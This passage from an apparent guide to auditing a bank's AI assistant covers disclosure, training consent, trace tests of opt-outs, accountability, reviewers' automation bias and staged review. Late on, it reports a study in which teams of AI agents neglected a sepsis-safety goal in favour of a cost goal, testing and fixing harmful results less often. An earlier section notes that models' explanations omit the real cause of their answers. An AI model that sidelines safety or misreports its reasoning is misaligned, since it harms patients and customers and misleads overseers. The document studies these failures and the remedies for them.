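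In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is hard to accept because it had made little effort to find any. It also said it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handled complaints and to consult technical experts, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the potential violations.

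Researchers had already tried to measure compliance from outside. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for disclosures from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates, including 11 with both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no public notice might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law did not cover its software. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, where the students, who did not apply for jobs, would not have seen them. It might also have hidden the notice deep in its website, never heard of the law, or decided to keep an audit secret, or it might still be looking for an auditor. The researchers call this uncertainty "null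 compliance". An outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't tell how many of the rest should have complied.

The definition of a covered tool adds to the difficulty. The law applies if an employer relies solely on the software's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would have to disclose it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

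Even published information was hard to use. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audit reports, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they identified as possible audit reports really were, although the researchers had told them to record anything plausible. None of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. (Whether the bias audits were any good is a separate question.)

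Internal auditors can find out much of what the students could not. They can check which hiring tools the company pays for and compare the software's scores with recruiters' decisions. If nobody with a score below 60 got an interview all year, the company would struggle to argue that the score was a minor factor. For each candidate the law covers, the auditors can then compare the date of the notice with the date of the first score.

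### Does disclosure reduce trust?

Disclosing AI use can lower trust, which may give a company a reason to make its notices easy to miss. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people respond to such disclosure. In each, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who did not disclose it. The researchers attribute this to a feeling that using AI is less legitimate. The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

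*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some figures from these experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when participants were told that a person had reviewed the AI's work.

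Most of these examples concern people who hand part of their own work to AI, which may seem like cheating or laziness. A customer who opens a bank's chat window may expect a machine, so the results don't show how much trust the bank would lose. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes a field experiment closer to the bank's situation. On a Chinese freight platform with 11,000 truck drivers, disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%.

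Xu and colleagues also found that filler words and interjections made drivers more likely to respond, and partly offset the effect of disclosure. A company could therefore comply with the law by announcing a chatbot at the start of a call, then make it sound so human that the customer forgets it is a chatbot. Auditors who test comprehension only after the opening message would miss this, so they should test it again at the end of the conversation.

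Other results vary with setting and wording. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosures in news articles on 40 readers. Trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed, and readers also checked sources more. In advertising, MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* reports a 2026 study by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice in which disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, and by more for handmade products. However, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites earlier advertising research that found both positive and negative effects of disclosure.

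The penalty may also shrink as people get used to AI. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants. They argue that consumers' resistance to AI depends strongly on context, changes quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. The bank should therefore measure its own customers' reactions instead of assuming they will lose 16% or 20% of their trust.

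A notice may be working even if trust falls. Readers who check more sources may be responding sensibly, as may bank customers who ask a member of staff to confirm an important answer.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user discloses it. This gives companies a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, a company would still lose less trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was below half. Legal penalties make silence less attractive, but New York's experience suggests that a company could reasonably expect nobody to notice.

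Auditors should look for signs of this incentive in the notice's history. Product teams often try several versions of a page and keep the one that gets the most customers to finish a task. If the bank's team chose a pale grey notice at the bottom of the screen because more customers kept chatting, the auditors should run the comprehension test on both that version and the clearer one it replaced.

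## Auditing consent

Knowing that the assistant is a machine does not mean a customer has agreed to let the bank train AI on the conversation. The invented bank says it asks permission before using conversations for anything other than helping the customer. Auditors have to check whether customers had a real choice and whether the bank's systems respected it.

### What counts as consent

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets the best-known conditions for consent, which must be informed, specific, freely given and unambiguous. Consent is informed only if customers know who will use their data and why. It is specific if it covers a precise purpose, such as training the bank's AI, rather than a vague one like "improving our services". It is freely given if customers can refuse without losing something they need, such as the ability to dispute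 a fee.

People must also do something to show that they agree. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, does not count scrolling down a page as consent, according to the *National Law Review*. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the organisation must be able to show that the person consented.

Many AI products offer an opt-out instead of asking for consent, so the company processes users' personal data unless they object. An opt-out can be a useful safeguard, but leaving it unused does not count as consent under the GDPR.

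### When the organisation relies on something else

Consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. If the law requires a bank to keep records of some conversations, for example, asking a customer for permission to store them would be misleading, because the bank would keep them whatever the customer answered.

Companies that train AI often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for using personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) describes a three-step test. The company must identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people affected. The weighing depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, and a mention in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they could expect the use. The EDPB also lists financial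 data as highly private information whose use in AI may seriously affect people, so a bank would need a strong case.

If a company relies on legitimate interest, its auditors should check that someone completed the three-step test before training began and that the company stops using people's data when they object. They shouldn't report missing customer consent as a failure.

EU governments want to make this basis more secure. On October 21, 2026, they agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* that this would create massive loopholes. The European Parliament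 expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, so the text could still change. Even if it becomes law, the auditors can hold the invented bank to its statement to customers that it asks permission.

### Four separate permissions

A single "I agree" button may cover several uses of a conversation that customers would answer differently if the bank asked about each.

| Use | What the bank should offer | What the auditors check |
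|---|---|---|
| The assistant serves the customer. | A member of staff instead, if the bank presents this as a choice | Customers who decline the assistant reach a person and can get the same things done. |
| The bank stores the conversation. | An explanation of how long and why, and a choice only where the bank could really delete it | The bank deletes conversations when it said it would. |
| The bank uses the conversation for training. | A separate yes or no, which the customer can change later | Conversations from customers who refused do not reach any training data. |
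| The bank publishes the conversation, for instance in an advertisement. | A separate request for each conversation, showing exactly what others would see | Each published conversation has a matching permission. |

If customers can only get help from the assistant, the bank should tell them so and not call their use of it consent. Publication needs the most care, because the bank can't retrieve copies that other people have made.

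### The interface test

In the interface test, auditors go through the product as a new customer would, on every channel. They record each switch's default position, the exact wording, and the number of steps needed to accept, to refuse and later to withdraw. They also close the window without answering and check what the bank records.

Suppose the bank's app asks customers to "help us improve your experience", above a large "Accept" button and a small "Options" link. Accepting takes one tap and refusing takes three. The auditors can report the wording as too vague and the extra taps as an obstacle to refusing, even if the database has a consent record for every customer.

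Most evidence about such designs comes from cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking. In *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, Santos and Rossi (2021) examined about 400 banners and judged that 61% described their purposes too vaguely, for example as "user experience enhancement".

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured how the buttons on a consent request affect consent rates. They gave 40 people a browser extension that showed consent requests during their normal browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. About 93% of interactions never went beyond that page, so participants would rarely see a refusal button placed on the second page.

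The participants all lived in the United States, and most were students, so the bank shouldn't expect exactly the same effect. It can measure the effect on its own customers with a randomised comparison, as it can for notices. If 80% accept on the current screen and 55% accept on one with equally prominent buttons, the design accounts for 25 percentage points, and many of the bank's recorded agreements probably reflect the layout rather than a preference.

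Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 popular British websites in 2019. They checked whether each site required an explicit act of consent, let users refuse in no more clicks than it took to accept, and left optional boxes unticked by default. Only 11.8% met all three conditions.

Cookie banners have improved since then. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites. Compliance, which they measured by checking for a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. It was higher where regulators were more active. Their software found only about half the banners that people found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

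Withdrawing consent is often harder than giving it. Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, looked for a way to withdraw consent on 158 of the world's most popular websites. Only eight had a permanent icon or button for it. On about a fifth of the sites, visitors needed at least two steps to find the option, while the button to accept was visible from the start.

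Auditors should also find out who made each recorded choice. Website owners can add a signal that opts their pages out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that a single platform's default setting produced about three-quarters of these opt-outs in the paper's Czech and Slovak lists of sites. Defaults can also produce recorded agreement. If 90% of the bank's customers have training switched on, the auditors should ask how many of them chose that setting.

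### Agreeing without understanding

A product can pass the interface test and still mislead people. In July 2025 the magazine *Fast Company* reported that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some about intimate matters. To make a conversation searchable, users had to create a link and then tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text explained that the chat could appear in web searches.

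The box was off by default and users had to deliberately switch it on, so an auditor who only counted steps might have approved it. But some users probably thought they were just sending a link to a friend. OpenAI removed the option, which its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

A month earlier, users of Meta's AI app had posted conversations about medical and legal problems to a public feed, some apparently without realising that strangers could read them. Meta replied that chats stayed private unless users went through several steps to share them. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show that users understood the steps would make their chats public. In both cases, auditors could have asked people who had just completed the steps, "Who can see this conversation now?"

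*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 28 policies and related documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six used customers' chats for training by default. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users opted in, but in August 2025 it announced that it would do so unless they opted out. Existing users saw a window with a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms and a smaller switch for training, which was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without noticing the switch had formally agreed to training as well. Anthropic said that the data would help it build safer and more capable models, and that users could change the setting at any time.

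Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) reports that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training by default in September 2026. That month, some ChatGPT users complained in an online forum that their training switch had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected these complaints, along with OpenAI's reply that it respects opt-outs. Nobody seems to have verified the complaints, and several users in the EU said their switches had stayed off. An internal auditor could test this by opting out, updating the app, changing the plan, and checking both the switch and the stored preference after each step.

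### When the record differs from the choice

The stored preference matters because the screen can show a refusal while the system records a "yes". Many cookie banners follow an advertising-industry standard under which the browser stores the visitor's choice as a string of code. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) decoded these strings and compared them with what the visitor had done. Of 1,426 websites, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had made any choice. In a closer test of 560 sites, 27 recorded consent even after the visitor had refused. An auditor who checked only that each visitor had a consent record would have passed all of these sites.

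Kancherla and colleagues later studied withdrawals in the same way and found that 69 of 120 websites still kept advertising or analytics cookies after the researchers withdrew consent. On 101 of 281 websites that used consent-management software, outside companies that had been told of the visitor's consent were not told of the withdrawal. Some of these 101 cases may be false alarms, because one company's server can notify another without the browser showing it. Internal auditors can avoid this problem by checking the servers.

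### The trace test

In the trace test, auditors follow a refusal through every system that might receive the conversation. They first list these systems, using the schedules of automatic copying jobs and the records of outgoing data as well as the product team's diagram. At the bank, the list might include the conversation database, error logs, backups, the files staff use to grade answers, data feeds to the supplier and other vendors, and the training export (the conversations the bank prepares for training).

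Pressing a feedback button can also count as consent. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, giving one of Claude's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counted as consent to use the chat, even if the user had opted out of training. The auditors should press such buttons from some of their test accounts.

They then create marked accounts, a form of seeded case, and use them to hold conversations containing details that no real customer would mention. A made-up name is a poor marker on its own because the bank may strip names from the export. An odd story, such as a fee for replacing a bank card that a goat ate in Tromsø, is more likely to remain in the export and is easy to search for.

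Suppose the auditors create 60 accounts and agree to training in each one. They then opt out in 50 accounts and leave training on in the other ten. After opting out, they hold a marked conversation in each of the 50 accounts, then search the next training export for those conversations.

| Marked accounts | Number | Found in the export |
|---|---|---|
| Left training on | 10 | 10 |
| Opted out and chatted later the same day | 3 | 3 |
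| Opted out and chatted on a later day | 47 | 0 |

The ten accounts that kept training turned on show that the search works. If it had found none of their conversations, finding none from the opted-out accounts would not have shown that the opt-out worked. The ten accounts also show what share of conversations the bank exports. If it exported only one in five, three hits among the 50 opted-out accounts would suggest that about 15 had passed the filter.

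The auditors trace the three conversations to a nightly copy. At 1 a.m., software copies the day's conversations, except those of customers on the opt-out list, into the store the bank uses to build its exports. However, the bank doesn't update that list until 3 a.m. If a customer opts out at 4 p.m. and chats at 5 p.m., the software copies the conversation before the list includes the opt-out.

Three failures in 50 is 6%, but this is a poor estimate of the rate among real customers because it depends on when the auditors happened to chat. People may often opt out just before they type something private, in which case the real rate could be much higher. Now that the auditors know the cause, they don't need to estimate, because a program can compare the time of each real customer's opt-out with the times of the conversations in the export, and do the same for earlier exports. The 47 clean accounts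 don't rule out other faults, since the 95% upper bound on the rate of such faults is still about 6%.

Updating the list at midnight would shorten the gap but not close it, because a customer could still opt out at half past twelve. It would be safer to check current preferences when the bank builds the export and again just before training starts. The auditors should then repeat the test with more accounts that chat soon after opting out.

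The auditors can inspect what the bank sends to its supplier but probably can't search the supplier's own systems. They could ask the supplier to search for the marked conversations. If the supplier refuses, they should tell the board that they traced the data only as far as the bank's own systems.

### Withdrawal after training

Suppose a customer agrees in March to let a bank train a model on a conversation, the bank trains the model in April, and the customer withdraws consent in May. Under the GDPR, the withdrawal does not make the April training unlawful. But the bank should stop using the conversation and delete it from the training data, unless it has another legal reason to keep it.

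The model is harder to deal with because each conversation makes small changes to many of its numbers, and other conversations change the same numbers, so engineers can't find one customer's share and remove it. Yet the model may have memorised part of the text and could later repeat it. The EDPB therefore does not treat a model trained on personal data as automatically anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

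When a company promises to delete a customer's data, it could mean any of the following:

- Deleting the conversation from the training data keeps it out of future models but leaves the current one unchanged.
- Filtering the model's answers can stop it repeating the text, but the information may remain in the model.
- Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. This costs less than retraining but is hard to verify, and researchers have sometimes recovered "unlearned" information by training the model a little more.
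- Retraining the model from scratch without the data removes its influence, but few companies could afford to do this for every withdrawal.

Auditors should find out which of these the company does and whether its privacy notice gives customers the same impression. They can also give the model the beginning of a marked conversation and see whether it supplies the rest. If it does, the text is still in the model. A negative result is inconclusive, because a different prompt might bring the text out.

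The bank would be in a worse position if it trained a model on the three conversations from the opted-out accounts, or on real ones like them, because it would have used them without permission. The EDPB says that if a company has used data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase that part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2021 that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled users about facial recognition, and the settlement required the company to delete models it had built with their photographs.

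A conversation is much easier to remove before a model is trained on it than afterwards. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. The bank could hold each export for 30 days and remove the conversations of anyone who opts out in the meantime. It should also record which exports it used for each model. Otherwise, when a customer withdraws consent, the bank won't know which models were trained on their conversations.

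## Auditing accountability and human review

A badly timed copying job put the marked conversations into the training export, and someone at the invented bank now has to stop the export, find the cause and remove the conversations. Auditors can test accountability by dividing it into four requirements. The product must have a named owner with the authority to change or stop it. The bank must keep records that let another person reconstruct a decision. Someone must be able to correct a wrong decision, and people who neglect these duties must face consequences.

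### Asking the owner to use the power

COSO suggests a responsibility matrix for important parts of an AI tool, such as its instructions and the documents it looks up. The matrix shows who does the work, who answers for it, and whom they must consult or inform. COSO also warns that giving ownership to people who lack the necessary skills "invites failure". But a matrix can name someone who has never had permission to change anything, so the auditors should ask the owner to demonstrate that they can make changes.

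The auditors could first ask the assistant's owner to name the last change she ordered, then look for it in the deployment log. They would then ask her to stop the assistant, first on a test copy and later, with the board's agreement, on one live channel at a quiet hour, and time how long it takes for customers to reach a member of staff instead. If she has to call an engineer, who has to ask a director, the director holds the power to stop the assistant and the matrix is wrong. The auditors should repeat the test with her deputy, because the assistant also runs when she is away.

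The owner may also have reasons not to use the power, so the auditors should look for weeks when errors or complaints rose sharply and find out what she did.

To test whether mistakes are corrected, auditors can take refusals the bank has admitted were wrong and check whether the money reached the customers. They should also ask whether anyone searched for other customers with the same problem.

For neglected duties, COSO suggests performance reviews, retraining and escalation of repeated violations. At the bank, the auditors would check whether the managers responsible for the empty review log faced any consequences, and would record a finding if they had not. But consequences can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed for the failures of a system they barely controlled. A reviewer who has a few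 seconds for each refusal is in that position, and the manager who set the pace is more responsible.

### Rebuilding decisions from the logs

For the reconstruction test, the auditors pick 60 refusals at random and ask a colleague who has never worked on the product to reconstruct each one. The colleague needs the customer's message, the model version, the bank's instructions, the refund rules that applied, the account as it stood that day, the assistant's draft, what the reviewer saw and did, and the message the customer received.

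Auditors can't reliably find out why an assistant refused a request by running it again, because the account may have changed and the model may answer differently. Asking the assistant for its reason is also unreliable. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

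Suppose the colleague can rebuild only 51 of the 60 refusals. The other nine all date from before March, when staff overwrote the old refund rules with new ones. The bank can't tell whether those nine refusals were correct when it sent them, so it can't defend or correct them with any confidence. It could prevent this by keeping every version of the rules.

The bank also has to delete conversations when it promised to. The auditors should check that it keeps them at least until customers can no longer dispute a decision.

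### Following responsibility to the supplier

The bank rents its model, so another company controls some of what the owner is accountable for. The auditors can trace one plausible failure through the contract, such as the supplier updating the model on a Friday and the assistant then getting the refund rules wrong.

| What has to happen | Who should do it | How the auditors can test it |
|---|---|---|
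| Someone notices that the answers have changed. | The bank, after notice from the supplier | Compare the dates of the last three updates with the dates of the notices. |
| Someone restores the earlier version. | The supplier, at the owner's request | Make the request for the test copy and time the response. |
| Someone explains the wrong refusals. | The bank, using its own records and the supplier's | Ask the supplier for its records of five decisions made four months ago. |
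| Someone compensates the customers. | The bank, which may then claim against the supplier | Compare the contract's limit on liability with a realistic loss. |

The contract may leave a gap if each company expects the other to watch for changes. It may also give the bank rights that it can't use in time, such as the right to send a written request that the supplier has 30 days to answer.

The bank remains responsible to its customers regardless of the contract. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

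### Automation bias

Companies often point to human review as proof that someone is accountable for an AI product's decisions. The main weakness of human review is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and overlook evidence against it. The bank's reviewers can quickly approve refusals without much thought, because each one is fluent and finished, and nearly all are correct.

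In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored about 85% on average, and those given the flawed ones about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

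The trial was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. All the participants had taken the course, so the results don't show whether it helped. But 20 hours of training was not enough to protect the doctors, which is a reason to doubt a bank that responds to a bad audit result by promising to train its reviewers.

The design of the review screen can also affect reviewers' decisions. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If the bank's reviewers can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, they have a similar reason to approve. The auditors should count the steps for each choice, as they do when testing consent.

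### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to compare the tests and treatments that doctors billed for with their patients' diagnoses. If a combination was not on Cigna's list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for denial. According to internal documents, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each one. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

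One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could have exposed only a small share of any mistakes.

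Cigna (2023) replied that it used the process for only about 50 low-cost procedures, after patients had received their treatment, and that the denials made up less than 1% of its claims. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims in the process and that its doctors reviewed those whose codes didn't match. It also said that the software merely matched codes and involved no algorithms or AI. Matching codes against a list is a very simple algorithm in the ordinary sense. These points limit how much harm the process could have done, but they don't show what the doctors did with the other 6%.

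Patients sued Cigna in 2023, arguing that their insurance plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its doctors did make the decisions, because they used PxDx to deny claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that a plan with such a promise does not let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button".

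The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it took the patients' allegations as true. It dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients dropped out of the case because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx was not used on their insurance claims.

Cigna's lawyers later called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) and said the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. By August 2026, the date of the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027. No court had yet decided how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims.

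The bank could face the same argument about its own promise unless the criterion specifies what a reviewer must examine as well as what they can access.

### What the bank's review figures mean

The invented bank's reviewers spend a median of 11 seconds on each refusal and overturn 0.8% of them. The auditors also seeded the queue with 40 wrong refusals, and the reviewers caught 22.

A median of 11 seconds means that half the reviews took that long or less. To judge whether this is enough, the auditors can time themselves doing the review properly. If opening the account and checking the rules takes at least 40 seconds in even the simplest cases, at least half the reviews were incomplete. The software's timings can be too long or too short, though. A reviewer may leave a case open while making coffee, or read several cases first and then approve them all within seconds.

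Auditors can use staffing records to check whether reviewers have enough time for each case. A reviewer who receives 1,200 refusals in a seven-hour day has 21 seconds for each, even without breaks. If a proper review takes 40 seconds, the control cannot work as designed, however conscientious the reviewer is.

Very different situations can produce the same overturn rate, so a rate of 0.8% does not by itself show that the assistant is almost always right, though a manager may present it that way. The table assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct refusal.

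| Wrong refusals in every 1,000 drafts | Share that reviewers catch | Refusals overturned | Wrong refusals sent to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 16 | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |

A target for overturns would not help, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct refusals. The auditors should therefore repeat the review of the overturned cases as well, which is quick when there are so few.

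Seeded cases can distinguish between the situations in the table. The bank's reviewers caught 55% of the planted errors, and with only 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Reviewers who really caught 80% would do this badly only about once in 3,000 such tests. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the assistant's true error rate is roughly the overturn rate divided by the detection rate:

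0.8% ÷ 0.55 = about 1.5%

So about 15 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. Reviewers catch eight of them, and customers receive the other six or seven. Because the detection rate is uncertain, customers might receive between three and 12.

The auditors should also look at which errors the reviewers missed. Reviewers might have caught 18 of the 20 errors visible on the account page, such as a fee charged twice, but only four of the 20 that required reading an earlier conversation. That would suggest they missed errors because of the screen or the time allowed rather than carelessness.

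To find out how much of the problem is automation bias, the auditors can show reviewers the assistant's draft for some seeded cases and withhold it for others, chosen at random. If reviewers reach the right answer far more often without the draft, seeing it is probably causing their errors.

Auditors can also compare reviewers' approvals with the outcomes of customers' disputes. ProPublica reported a congressional committee chair's figures for a different Cigna process, in which members of its Medicare Advantage plans ask for approval before treatment. Members appealed about one in five denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. But if the bank's reviewers approved over 99% of the drafts and the bank then reverses most of the refusals that customers dispute, the auditors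 should ask what the dispute review involves that the first review doesn't.

### Reducing review in stages

Reviewing every case forever is expensive, and reviewers who almost never see an error tend to stop looking for one. Some organisations therefore review every case at first, then fewer as evidence accumulates.

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians review the system's work in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) allows the pilot to run for 12 months in its *Agreement* with the company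 and states that this is not an endorsement.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, used different thresholds. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Separate counts for each class make sense, because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may still make mistakes with antidepressants. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about this pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*.

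Each threshold based on the number of patients also needs a limit on errors, because that number measures only how much the system has been used. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If they find none in 500, it is about 0.6%. These bounds assume that the physicians catch every serious error. If they caught only 55%, as the bank's reviewers did, the bound after 100 patients would be about 5.4%.

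Before review after the fact replaces prior approval, an auditor would want evidence that serious errors are rare or absent, that physicians catch errors planted to test them, and that mistakes can still be corrected. The last condition matters because a later review can't stop a patient from using the wrong cream. That may be acceptable if the cream causes a mild rash, but it would not be for a drug that can harm a foetus.

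The move to sampling needs more evidence. Some side effects take weeks to appear, so the company should have followed patients long enough to see them. The first 500 patients should also include enough people with complicating factors, such as pregnancy or other medicines. If nearly all of the 500 were healthy students, the company can learn little from the results about other patients.

Once sampling begins, the sample size determines how long a problem can continue. Suppose a system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them with a serious error, and a physician checks 20 each week. The physician would have about an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week, and would take between five and six weeks on average to find the first one. By then, about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The organisation should decide in advance what would bring back full review, such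 as one serious error, a new model or a new type of treatment.

The example bank is not ready to reduce its review. Its reviewers missed 18 of 40 planted errors, so their findings are not good evidence that the assistant is safe with less checking. To review less, the bank would also have to change what it tells customers, since it promises to review every refusal.

### Products made of several agents

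Some products divide work among several AI agents, programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks. In a later version of the bank's assistant, one agent might read the account, another apply the refund rules and a third write the reply. Each agent could follow its instructions and the customer could still be wrongly refused a refund, with no agent assigned to check the decision.

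*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both was impossible, so the researchers could tell from the finished software which goal the agents had favoured. Each team had one agent as project manager and eight as coders, and the researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

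Teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. Therefore, an auditor can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

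The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social-psychology term for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. Teams ran the finished sepsis software on real data less often, discovered harmful results less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the gap by 84%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the analysis is correlational and the AI model that labelled the behaviours already had access to the outcome of each run. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

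Srinivasan and colleagues also tested remedies, which are more directly useful to an auditor. Neither telling every coder that it was responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety specification written by the project manager raised it by about 15 points, and the two together raised it by about 32. The combination was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. They tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

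If the bank adopts such a team, a person must still own the product, but the auditors should also check whether a lead agent is assigned to review the final reply and can hold it back. They can plant errors in the handoffs between agents, for instance by removing the note that the bank charged a fee twice, and count how many wrong refusals the team stops. Running the same cases on a test copy without the lead agent would show whether that agent makes a difference.

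## Auditing escalation

The invented bank's reviewers see only refusals. If a customer writes that her debts have left her with no reason to live, no reviewer will read the message unless the assistant passes it to someone. That hand-off is an escalation, and it helps her only if the person who receives it has the authority and means to act.

### Three paths

The bank needs separate escalation paths for customer cases, product faults and employee concerns, because each has to reach a different person. The table shows criteria the bank might set.

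| | Customer's case | Product incident | Staff concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer seems to be in danger or disputes a payment. | The assistant does something that could harm other customers too. | An employee believes that managers are ignoring or hiding a risk. |
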